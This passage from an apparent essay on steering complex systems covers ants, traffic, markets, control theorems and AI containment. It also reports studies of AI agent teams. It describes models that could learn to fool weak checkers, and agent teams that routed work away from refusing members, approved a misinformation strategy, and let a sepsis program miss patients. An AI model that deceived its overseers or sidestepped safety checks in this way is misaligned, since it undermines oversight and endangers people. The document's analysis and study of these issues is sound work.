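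The United States had already had the same trouble on a larger scale. *On the Eradication of Imported Fire Ants* (Lofgren and Weidhaas, 1972) reports that Congress set up a programme in 1957, at first only to control and contain fire ants, and that the programme adopted a bait called mirex in the early 1960s. Attempts at eradication followed later that decade. The pesticides were effective, but the ants moved back into treated land, according to the University of Tennessee. "We can control them, but we can't eradicate them," a University of Georgia researcher concluded in the Los Angeles Times article *Pesky Fire Ant Defies Eradication Efforts*. Later work by USDA-ARS (2010), the research arm of the US Department of Agriculture, combined bait with the ants' natural enemies to keep their numbers down. By then fire ants occupied more than 320 million acres.

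Most successful ant eradications have covered tiny areas. In *Improving invasive ant eradication as a conservation tool*, Hoffmann, Luque and colleagues (2016) counted 144 successful campaigns against various ants worldwide, which together cleared about 9,500 hectares. The port of Brisbane accounts for 8,300 of those hectares, though part of that gain has since been lost. The other 143 campaigns averaged about 8 hectares, or roughly a dozen football pitches.

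### One car among twenty

In dense traffic, cars can stop and start even when there is no accident or roadworks ahead. One driver slows slightly, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and the disturbance grows as it travels backwards along the road. Each driver only wants to keep up with the car in front, and their combined reactions create the wave.

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) produced stop-and-go waves with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres round, then tried to remove them by controlling the speed of just one car. The controlled car held the average speed of the traffic unless safety required it to slow down. The gap in front of it grew when the car ahead sped up and shrank when that car braked, so neither the controlled car nor the one behind it had to brake much.

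In one run with 21 cars, the researchers changed the target speed in steps:

| Start (seconds) | Target speed of the controlled car | Variation in speed (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (per car per km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | None; a wave has appeared | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 |
| 126 | 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 |
| 222 | 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 |
| 292 | 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 |
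| 347 | 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 |
| 415 | 7.5 m/s | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 |
| 463 | None; the driver takes over again | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 |

At 7.5 metres per second (27 km/h), the variation in speed was 81 per cent lower than in the original wave, and the cars used 43 per cent less fuel. At 8 metres per second, the controlled car was faster than the traffic, so it repeatedly caught up and had to brake, and a wave returned. A wave also returned when the researchers switched the controller off, so the improvement lasted only while the controller was running.

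An observer chose the target speed in that run. In another, with 22 cars, the controller worked out a target by averaging its own speed over the previous 38 seconds, about one lap. This cut the variation by 55 per cent and fuel use by 28 per cent, although slightly fewer cars got round per hour. It is close to a direct counterexample to the whirlpool argument. The controller used its own speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the car in front, and it had no model of the other drivers. (The researchers did use a simulation of human drivers to choose its settings, so they knew more than the controller did.)

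The single-lane track also made things easy, because nobody could overtake. The researchers told the drivers to close any gap that opened and not to guess whether the special car was driving itself.

Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, tried a similar idea in the morning rush hour on a four-lane motorway near Nashville. When one controlled car met a wave, they compared the traffic in front of it with the traffic behind. The variance of the speeds (the square of the measure in the table) was 52 per cent lower among cars up to 400 metres behind. Stop-and-go driving began to reappear after about 600 metres, and over the full 1,400 metres behind the car there was no benefit. The exact figures don't mean much because they come from one car and one wave, but the short reach makes sense, since people can change lanes on a motorway and there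 are always new drivers further back.

The car was one of 100 that the team put on the road that week. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, the project's own page, claims that controlling about 5 per cent of the traffic is enough to smooth the waves. But drivers respond to the controlled cars, as Steinhardt would expect. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, note that absorbing a wave can take a gap of up to 320 metres. In earlier field tests, other drivers cut into such gaps, and impatient ones tailgated the car leaving the gap. Ji and colleagues therefore used nine weeks of rush-hour data to estimate what smoothing could achieve if no gap were longer than about 160 metres, and found that carbon dioxide emissions from cars would fall by 10 to 14 per cent, depending on the lane. The ring road suggests a much larger saving,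 but waves there were about ten times as frequent as on a real motorway. The smaller saving is still worth having, although the estimate relies on knowing in hindsight how each wave developed.

### A five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, with American share prices already falling, a fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that was set to sell 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of these contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. That raised the number of trades, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The price of the futures fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

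The fund's program had followed its instructions. Rushby's *On Emergent Misbehavior* shows how a system can fail even though every part is correct. Suppose engineers have proved that parts A and B together have one desirable property, and that A and C together have another. When all three run together, C may still disturb how A and B interact, and the first property fails. Nobody can list every such interaction in advance. Rushby therefore recommends barriers that stop parts from affecting each other in unintended ways, and monitors that shut a part down when it breaks assumptions that other parts depend on.

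The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, had an automatic safeguard of this sort, which stopped trading in them for five seconds at 2:45:28 pm. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. The pause interrupted the loop long enough for buyers to come back, without setting a price or forbidding anyone to sell.

Individual shares traded on other exchanges, without an equivalent safeguard, and many kept falling. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. The contrast suggests that the pause helped, but the futures might have recovered without it.

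Regulators soon introduced a five-minute pause for any share in the S&P 500 that moved 10 per cent within five minutes, and later replaced it with moving price bands. They also changed the rules for halting the whole market, which dated from the crash of 1987 and did not take effect in 2010 because the fall was too small. Since 2013, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 has stopped trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020.

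China's version, introduced in January 2016, stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Traders who saw the index nearing a limit had a strong reason to sell before they were locked in. On 7 January, the market shut for the day within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule that night. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the regulator itself acknowledged that the limits had drawn prices towards them. Among these cases, this is the clearest support for Steinhardt, because the traders were responding to the control as well as to each other.

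### What the working levers have in common

The levers work at very different speeds, and they aim at different degrees of control:

| Collective | Lever | What people could measure | How soon they could tell | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockroaches | Members: robots replace some of them | Where the group settles | Within three hours | Make one choice more likely |
| Fire ants | Internal channel: poison in shared food | Colonies found by searchers | Months or years | Remove every colony in an area |
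| Ring-road traffic | Interaction: one car follows differently | Variation in speed | About a minute | Keep traffic flowing smoothly |
| Futures market | Limit on the whole: a pause | Price | Seconds | Interrupt a fall |

In each success, people could tell from one overall quantity whether their intervention was working, without following each ant or trade. But the quantity had to reflect the whole collective, which the colony count at Richlands did not.

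Feedback also has to be fast relative to how quickly the collective changes. A year-long survey is fast enough for ants if the treated area covers all of them plus a generous margin. In the futures market, even a one-minute delay would have been too long.

Most of these methods work through the collective's own behaviour. Four robots could make a shelter a place where cockroaches stayed, although they could not have pushed the 12 cockroaches into it. The bait relies on worker ants to deliver it, and the controlled car relies on drivers' habit of following the car in front. A trading halt is the exception because it stops everyone, but the recovery still depends on traders deciding to buy.

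Most of the aims were modest, and nobody controlled details such as each cockroach's path or the price of each share. Eradicating ants is the most ambitious aim in the table, and it has the worst record over large areas.

This partly answers Steinhardt. Several of his examples are single interventions that people cannot easily adjust, such as building a highway. Singapore instead charges drivers to use busy roads. Drivers still adapt, but Singapore regularly reviews the charges, raising them where traffic is too slow and lowering them where it moves freely.

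### Collectives that adapt to their controllers

None of these collectives, as a collective, knew that someone was trying to control it, let alone planned to resist. The cockroaches treated anything that smelled right as a companion, and the ants could not have questioned the sudden supply of corn. The market comes closest to an exception, because its members are people and programs that analyse the rules, and it is also where a control backfired most clearly. Even so, the Chinese traders were protecting their own money rather than cooperating to defeat the regulator.

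These cases show that people can steer a collective that nobody designed, but they are weak evidence about whether people can steer one that works against its controllers. Pests and pathogens are an intermediate case, because they evolve resistance to control measures without understanding anything.

In the 1980s, pest controllers began using baits that mixed poison with glucose, a sugar that German cockroaches normally like. Within about a decade, entomologists had found populations that refused the bait because glucose tasted bitter to them. Cockroaches with this trait survived and bred, so using the bait made the trait more common, even though no cockroach had worked out that the bait was dangerous.

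Bacteria do the same with antibiotics. Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria, and one in 100 million happens to resist drug A. About ten survive the treatment and can multiply. If one in 100 million resists drug B, independently of resistance to drug A, then only one in 10¹⁶ resists both, and the chance that the infection contains even one such bacterium is about one in ten million. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. Giving the drugs in sequence is much riskier, because the survivors of drug A can grow back to a billion before drug B is given.

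Combining drugs works because evolution can't prepare bacteria for a drug they have not met. They can adapt only by dying in large numbers, which a laboratory can usually detect. Steinhardt argues that if developers train an AI model with checkers who are easy to fool and improve them gradually, the model could learn to deceive them in small steps, much as weak doses of an antibiotic help bacteria become resistant. He would rather start with good checkers, so that a model would need to make one large leap to deceive them.

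A planner would not need the small steps. It could work out what its controllers were measuring and give them the reading they wanted, which bacteria cannot do when a doctor takes a sample. The searchers at Richlands got a reassuring count because the ants happened to live where nobody had looked, but ants that understood the survey would have moved there on purpose.

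## Do mathematical results rule out control of systems we cannot predict?

People have steered cockroaches and traffic without being able to predict them in detail, but a few successes can't show that control is always possible. Some writers on AI think mathematics proves that it isn't. They rely mainly on two arguments from cybernetics, about what a controller needs, and two from the theory of computation, about what anyone can find out about a program before running it.

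### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, who explained how a chess machine could outplay its designer, also worked out how many different responses a controller needs. For example, suppose milk arrives at a dairy 1 to 8 degrees too warm, always by a whole number of degrees, and the chiller can either stay off or cool a batch by 4 degrees. If the operator cools only the batches that are more than 4 degrees too warm, every batch leaves 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees too warm.

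No other policy gets the number of outcomes below four. With eight disturbances and two settings, at least four of the disturbances must share a setting. The chiller takes the same amount off each of them, so they leave at four different temperatures. More settings would help:

| Chiller settings (degrees of cooling) | Fewest possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0, 4 | 4 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6 | 2 |
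| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 |

The number of outcomes is always at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an article on the cybernetics site Principia Cybernetica, puts this in logarithms and adds one term:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V stands for variety, measured in bits. The eight disturbances (D) have 3 bits of variety and the two responses (R) have 1, so the outcomes (E) must have at least 2 bits, which means at least four outcomes. K is buffering, meaning anything that reduces variety without action by the controller. If better-insulated lorries delivered milk at only four different temperatures, K would be 1 and the dairy could reduce the outcomes to two.

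Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected the law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message. A controller therefore needs information as well as responses, because an operator with eight settings but no thermometer cannot tell which setting to use.

The law assumes that two different disturbances, met with the same response, never lead to the same outcome. This holds for a chiller that subtracts a fixed number of degrees, but not for a large tank of water at the target temperature, because any batch left in it long enough reaches the same temperature. One response then deals with all eight disturbances. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" and warned that treating it as a general truth could make designers overlook good options.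 The formula still holds if we count the tank as buffering, but then we cannot tell how many responses a controller needs without knowing how much buffering there is.

The number of possible responses also multiplies when a controller can act more than once. For example, a chiller with three on-off stages, which remove 4, 2 and 1 degrees, has eight combinations and can bring every batch to the same temperature.

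The argument about AI is that a system much more inventive than its controllers will produce more kinds of problems than the controllers have responses for. This is serious for anyone who has to correct each mistake separately, such as a programmer reviewing thousands of lines of AI-written code an hour, but much less so where one response covers many cases. If a network cable is the system's only connection to the outside, unplugging it blocks every outgoing message, including those nobody thought of.

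### Must a good controller contain a model?

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) says that its theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". If this is right, controlling an AI system would require a model of it, and a good enough model of a weakly emergent system might be as complicated as the system itself.

Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about what will happen. It is zero if the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest of the regulators that minimize this entropy give one fixed response to each state of the system. They called such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping".

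The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a regulator has achieved the lowest possible entropy, but in some state of the system it chooses at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Shifting the odds towards whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes more lopsided and lower the entropy, just as a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit but a coin that lands heads 75 per cent of the time has 0.81. But the entropy was already as low as possible. All the responses that the regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so a simpler regulator can drop all but one of them.

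Conant and Ashby's proof covers only some good regulators, although their paper's title refers to every good regulator. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out this limit in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Conant and Ashby admitted it, and described the other good regulators as "unnecessarily complex".

A bigger weakness is the definition of "model". A regulator counts as a model if it gives one fixed response to each state, even if that response is the same for every state. By this definition, a bolted door is a model of burglars. The blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls this notion of a model "rather silly", and Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that it applies even to systems that use no internal model. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) also complains that the definitions of "model" and "goodness" are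 loose. Low entropy is an odd measure of goodness because a predictable outcome can be a bad one, as when a gardener poisons every plant.

The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the complete state of the system, which nobody can do with a large neural network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) credits the theorem with inspiring later work but says its premises are highly unlikely to hold in the real world.

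Virgo and colleagues proved a different version. An observer chooses a "good set" of situations, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. A regulator is good if, from at least one starting situation, it and its surroundings stay in the good set forever. They showed that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently with new readings. But the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer might attribute different ones to the same machine.

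Neither theorem sets a minimum for how detailed a controller's model must be, so neither supports the idea that controlling a whirlpool's width requires a complete model of the stream.

### The proof that no checker can catch every harmful program

A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does. Every known perfect number is even, but nobody has proved that odd ones don't exist. A student could write a program in an afternoon that tests the odd numbers one by one and erases a hospital's records if it ever finds a perfect one. Every line would be easy to read, but nobody knows whether the program would do any harm.

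*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, uses programs of this kind to prove that no procedure can identify every harmful program. The proof starts from the halting problem. Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly answer, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. An author can make the catalogue wrong by looking up his own book and doing the opposite of what the entry says.

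The proof about harm then takes four steps:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm can always tell whether a given program, run on a given input, will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and does something harmful if T finishes.
3. The new program does harm if T halts on I, and does none if T runs for ever.
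4. Harm's answer about the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to almost any question about what programs do, though not to questions about how they are written, such as their length. If some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into the two groups. Alfonseca and colleagues note that displaying superintelligence is such a behaviour, so we might not be able to recognise a superintelligence by examining its code.

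The step from all programs to one superintelligent machine assumes that the machine can run any program and that the world can supply any input. No algorithm can then decide, for every input, whether that one machine will do harm. This is reasonable, but an ordinary laptop also meets the assumption, apart from its limited memory, so the theorem has very little to do with intelligence.

The result rules out a procedure that covers every case, always gives an answer and is never wrong, but not one that is allowed to be overcautious. Java compilers, for instance, reject a program if they can't establish that each local variable has a value before the program uses it. They therefore reject some harmless programs, which programmers accept. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude such caution by definition. They call a machine "containable" only if there is a strategy that stops it when there is reason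 to predict harm and allows it to run otherwise. A machine that is permanently switched off doesn't satisfy this definition, although most people would call it contained.

The theorem also leaves open whether people can settle any particular case. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are very simple programs that start with a blank tape and write as many marks as any program of their size can before stopping. In 2016, the best candidate with five internal states was one that stopped after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other programs showed no sign of stopping, but nobody had proved that they never would. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all the remaining five-state programs with a computer-checked proof, which confirmed the candidate. The six-state case is still open. A five-state program is vastly simpler than an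 AI system, so this result is only mildly encouraging.

The hospital's managers can run the program on a computer that has no access to the records, without waiting for a breakthrough in number theory.

### Systems built to be checkable

Engineers can already prove that some programs behave correctly, including ones that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this but think such proofs don't help with superintelligence, because they work only for restricted kinds of program and input. A machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty would take in the whole state of the world.

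Melo and colleagues reply that the impossibility applies to arbitrary AI systems, and that engineers can choose which systems they build. They can start with parts whose properties they have proved and combine them in ways that preserve those properties. An ordinary neural network, for example, does a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations for each input, so it always finishes. In principle, someone could run it on every possible input and check every output, but even an input of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible values, which is far too many to test.

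Their more practical suggestion is to filter the outputs. A second program, the judge, checks whether each output is acceptable. If it isn't, the system replaces it with a harmless dummy answer that the judge is known to accept. Every output the system releases therefore passes the judge, however the network produced it.

Loops can break this guarantee. A language model writes one token after another until it produces a marker that ends the text, and developers usually add a limit in case the marker never comes. An agent puts another loop around the model, calling it again and again until the task is done. If the agent never finishes, the judge may never get a final output to examine. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to reach a final state that it can't leave. A counter could force this after a set number of steps. They also suggest rewarding the system by a formula such as

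U = R − α·e^(βt)

where R is the reward for the task, t is the time spent, and α and β set how fast the cost rises. If R can be at most 100, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per hour, then after about 46 hours no reward is worth the cost of carrying on.

The counter is the better idea because it sits outside the model and works whatever the model is pursuing. The formula guarantees a halt only if the system pursues what the formula rewards, but whether an AI system pursues its specified objective is the question Melo and colleagues set out to answer.

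Even a reliable counter can't cancel an order the agent sent, or stop another program it started, before its time ran out. Defining the judge is harder still, and Melo and colleagues concede that it is the main difficulty. To tell whether an email will hurt someone, the judge would have to know a great deal about the world. They also stress that a decidable question can still take too many steps to answer in practice. A computer with 1 megabit of memory, less than a typical phone photograph takes up, has 2 to the power of one million possible states. They propose designing systems that someone could check in about 2⁸⁰ steps, which would take two weeks on a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second.

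All these measures reduce what a system can do. The judge uses computing time, and the dummy answers make the system less accurate. A time limit cuts off long tasks, so a 24-hour limit would have stopped GPT-6 Astra's 27-hour disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Proofs of correctness also take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines of code, took its developers roughly 20 person-years.

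The reply is therefore logically sound, and the objection that Alfonseca and colleagues raised becomes one about incentives. If checkable systems are slower and less useful, some developers will build systems that cannot be checked, even though no theorem forces them to.

### When the only forecast is to run the system

Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after a million steps much faster than working through every step. This is the most extreme case of weak emergence. He thinks such systems are common in nature and that irreducibility explains why complex systems are so hard to understand.

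In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether we can predict these systems if we don't need every detail. They studied Wolfram's 256 simplest cellular automata, the family that includes Rule 30. Their best example is Rule 146, in which a cell is filled in the next row if it and both its neighbours are filled, or if it is empty and exactly one neighbour is filled. The resulting pattern looks random.

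But anyone can predict the solid stretches of filled cells by subtraction, though not the speckled pattern around them. The cells inside a stretch stay filled because both their neighbours are filled, while the cell at each end becomes empty. A stretch of 33 cells therefore shrinks to 31 after one step, 27 after three and a single cell after 16. Three filled cells in a row can appear only inside what used to be a longer stretch.

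Israeli and Goldenfeld described this by grouping the cells in threes and marking a block as filled only if all three cells are. If you look only at every third row, the blocks follow a much simpler rule, in which a filled block stays filled only if both neighbouring blocks are filled. They looked for similar simplified descriptions of all 256 rules and found them for 240. Rule 30 was one of the 16 for which they found none, and they didn't know whether this was because they lacked computing power or because of something deeper.

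The result, 240 out of 256, is less reassuring than it sounds, because many of those rules were simple to begin with and nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 was the only rule in the family known to be irreducible, and its simple description is nearly useless. It lets us forecast perfectly that the sequence empty, filled, empty, filled, empty, which can occur in the starting row, will never appear afterwards. Israeli and Goldenfeld constructed an irreducible automaton with a more useful description by giving each cell a letter that follows Rule 110 and a digit that follows a simple rule. The digits are predictable, but only because the letters never affect them.

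Israeli and Goldenfeld argued in a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, that almost every cellular automaton has a simplified description at a large enough scale. But that description may not cover what people care about. AI developers, for instance, can forecast a model's average loss quite well, though that average doesn't show whether the model will give away a password, which takes only a few words.

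### Control without a forecast

Like a thermostat, a controller can use feedback instead of a forecast, even when small errors grow quickly. Imagine a machine that doubles any deviation from its target every second. A deviation of a billionth of a unit would grow to more than a whole unit in 30 seconds, so predicting the machine half a minute ahead would take absurdly precise measurements. Now let a controller measure the deviation x once a second, with an error e of at most 0.01, and push back by twice the measured amount. Then

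next deviation = 2x − 2(x + e) = −2e

After the first correction, the deviation never exceeds 0.02. The controller achieves this without predicting where the machine would have been in half a minute, but it has to act often. If it could act only every ten seconds, the same measuring error would double ten times and leave the machine about 10 units off target.

Conant and Ashby called feedback "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". Feedback responds only after an error has occurred, so some variation always remains. In their example, a cow's brain increases heat production when its blood cools. If icy air blows past the cow, however, its skin detects the cold and its temperature rises without falling first. The cow responds to the cause of the problem and keeps the slower feedback as a backup.

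This criticism matters most for irreversible mistakes, because feedback comes too late to correct them. A controller can prevent such mistakes only by acting on their causes, which requires some prediction, or by making them physically impossible.

### Yampolskiy's case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued longer and more broadly than most that advanced AI is uncontrollable. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he contends that nobody has shown that a superintelligence can be controlled, and that evidence from many fields, including Ashby's law and the Conant–Ashby theorem, suggests it can't. He concludes that people can't *fully* control advanced AI.

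Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control brakes at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. An aligned car guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to one. If the passenger has delegated control, the car doesn't wait for orders and may take them to the gym for their own good. As the car gets better at looking after the passenger, the passenger has less say, and Yampolskiy argues that no point on this scale offers both safety and control.

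He also makes a logical argument against explicit control. If a human gives the machine the order "Disobey!", the machine fails to follow it either way, because obeying means disobeying, and disobeying means doing what it was told.

The "Disobey!" paradox is valid, but it shows only that no system can carry out every order that can be put into words. A sergeant who gave a soldier that order would create the same paradox, and armies still function. The car example is a better argument, but the version that stops at the first safe place behaves like a competent taxi driver, and most passengers would say they control where a taxi goes. They leave the details of driving to the driver, but they choose the destination and can tell the driver to stop.

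The theorems also don't show that a system we can't fully control is uncontrollable. No pilot can rule out every failure, so nobody fully controls an airliner in Yampolskiy's sense, yet flying is very safe. Ashby's law depends on an assumption that is false when there is a good barrier, and the Conant–Ashby theorem is too weak to support a strong conclusion. Undecidability means that no single method works for all programs, so we may still be able to verify a particular one.

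Yampolskiy's argument about the burden of proof is stronger. He is right that nobody has proved that a superintelligence can be controlled. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence left nobody able to investigate, partial control might not be enough, and the lack of a proof that control is impossible would offer little reassurance.

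In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) present a proof, based on the halting problem and irreducibility, that perfect alignment and full control of AI agents are impossible. They too leave room for partial control, expecting "some degree of soft controllability" if agents with different aims keep one another in check. They had language models debate ten ethical topics while a dissenter, either a human or another model, tried to disrupt the consensus. The open models changed their opinions more often than the proprietary ones, and a model that is easy to sway is also easier for an attacker to use. The experiment shows how easily argument sways a model, but it didn't test whether a mixture of aims prevents harm.

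### Which degrees of control the theorems limit

The four arguments bear on different degrees of control:

| Argument | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requisite variety | Directing in detail, and steering if each disturbance needs its own response | Stopping or confining a system with one response that covers many cases |
| Conant–Ashby | Nothing directly | All degrees of control |
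| Halting problem and Rice's theorem | Guaranteeing in advance that any program whatever will stay within limits | Cautious checks, systems built to be checkable, and barriers that work without a prediction |
| Computational irreducibility | Directing in detail, and steering that relies on an exact long-range forecast | Coarse forecasts and fast feedback |

None of these results rules out stopping a system. Undecidability affects the decision to stop it, because no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will do harm. This is a precise version of Wiener's worry about the operator who has a switch but doesn't know when to use it. An operator who can't tell whether a system will do harm can still stop it early, but then loses whatever useful work it would have done.

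## Do groups of AI agents do things their members would not do alone?

Mathematical arguments about control usually treat an AI system as a single program, but many companies now divide work among several AI agents that send each other messages and check each other's results. Developers mostly test their models one at a time, so companies that use teams of agents need to know whether agents that behave well alone also behave well together.

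Sometimes they don't, though the effect depends heavily on the model and the task.

### Better for business, worse at following the rules

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents running on the same model. In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten tasks on enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies, so each client had a goal that a real company had allegedly pursued by unlawful means. One client was a regional bank that wanted to grow, in a task based on a discriminatory-lending case that cost Countrywide Financial $335 million.

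In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and the false ones tended to attract more views. The other had a limited budget and decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns emailed each other. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the same kinds of roles and asked it to imagine the discussion. A language model then graded each proposal for business value and for ethics, which here meant keeping to the rules that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. (Most of the researchers were at Anthropic.)

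With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals were better for business than single agents' proposals but scored 2.92 points lower for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. For example, proposals for expanding a social media company averaged 6.53 for ethics when a single agent wrote them and 3.41 when a team did.

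A language model might give higher ratings just for cautious wording, so the researchers also asked crowdworkers, who were not experts in ethics, to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the crowdworkers gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38. The language model's scores showed a similar difference, at 0.85 and 0.42.

Refusing had little effect inside a team. When one agent declined to help, the others stopped emailing it and sent their work to agents that were still taking part. The project can usually continue without a team member that refuses, whereas it ends if the agent was working alone.

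Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and concluded that dividing the work was a large part of the problem. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only had to search the web or project revenues did not. Their managers had not included the ethical limits in these smaller tasks. Checking each other's work didn't make up for this. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another agent for approval. The second agent had written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

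The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. This table shows how teams differed from single agents, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Sepsis | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| News | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |

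The ethics gap between single agents and teams nearly closed in two of the three settings, but the teams' business advantage nearly disappeared too, so a company would have had little reason to use a team of Opus 4.5 agents for those tasks. In the third setting, the news task, the newer model made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

Claude Sonnet 4 also showed a large gap, but the OpenAI models showed no consistent one. GPT-4.1 scored low for ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. Shen and colleagues therefore claim only that, in realistic situations, a model can follow its developer's rules alone and break them in a team, not that every model does.

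### A job that belongs to everyone

Some of the same researchers then looked for the cause and a remedy. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models, mainly on new versions of the sepsis and news tasks. The usual team had eight programmers and one manager that divided up the work.

In the sepsis task, the agents' program had to decide which of 100 patients to treat. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, and the instructions said that missing a case would be fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. If it treats n patients, the average cost in dollars is

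(4,000·n + 500·(100 − n)) / 100 = 500 + 35·n

This stays within the budget only if n is 14 or less, so even a program that made no mistakes could treat only half of the patients with sepsis. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, programs written by teams caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than programs written by single agents, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

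These figures suggest that teams become less safe as models become more capable, but the news task did not follow that pattern. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't assume that a team that behaves well on one task will behave as well on another.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for how each witness to an emergency is less likely to help if others are present. Programmers in a team ran the finished program on real data less often than a single agent did, so they were less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it, because the fault often lay in someone else's part of the program. People usually want an agent to stay within its assigned task, since one that rewrote its colleagues' files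 whenever it disagreed with them could do a lot of damage.

The researchers tried several ways of organising the team. In the following table, the middle column shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the usual team. The last column shows how much of that advantage remained after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it:

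| Arrangement | Advantage over the usual team | Advantage that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with a safety lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

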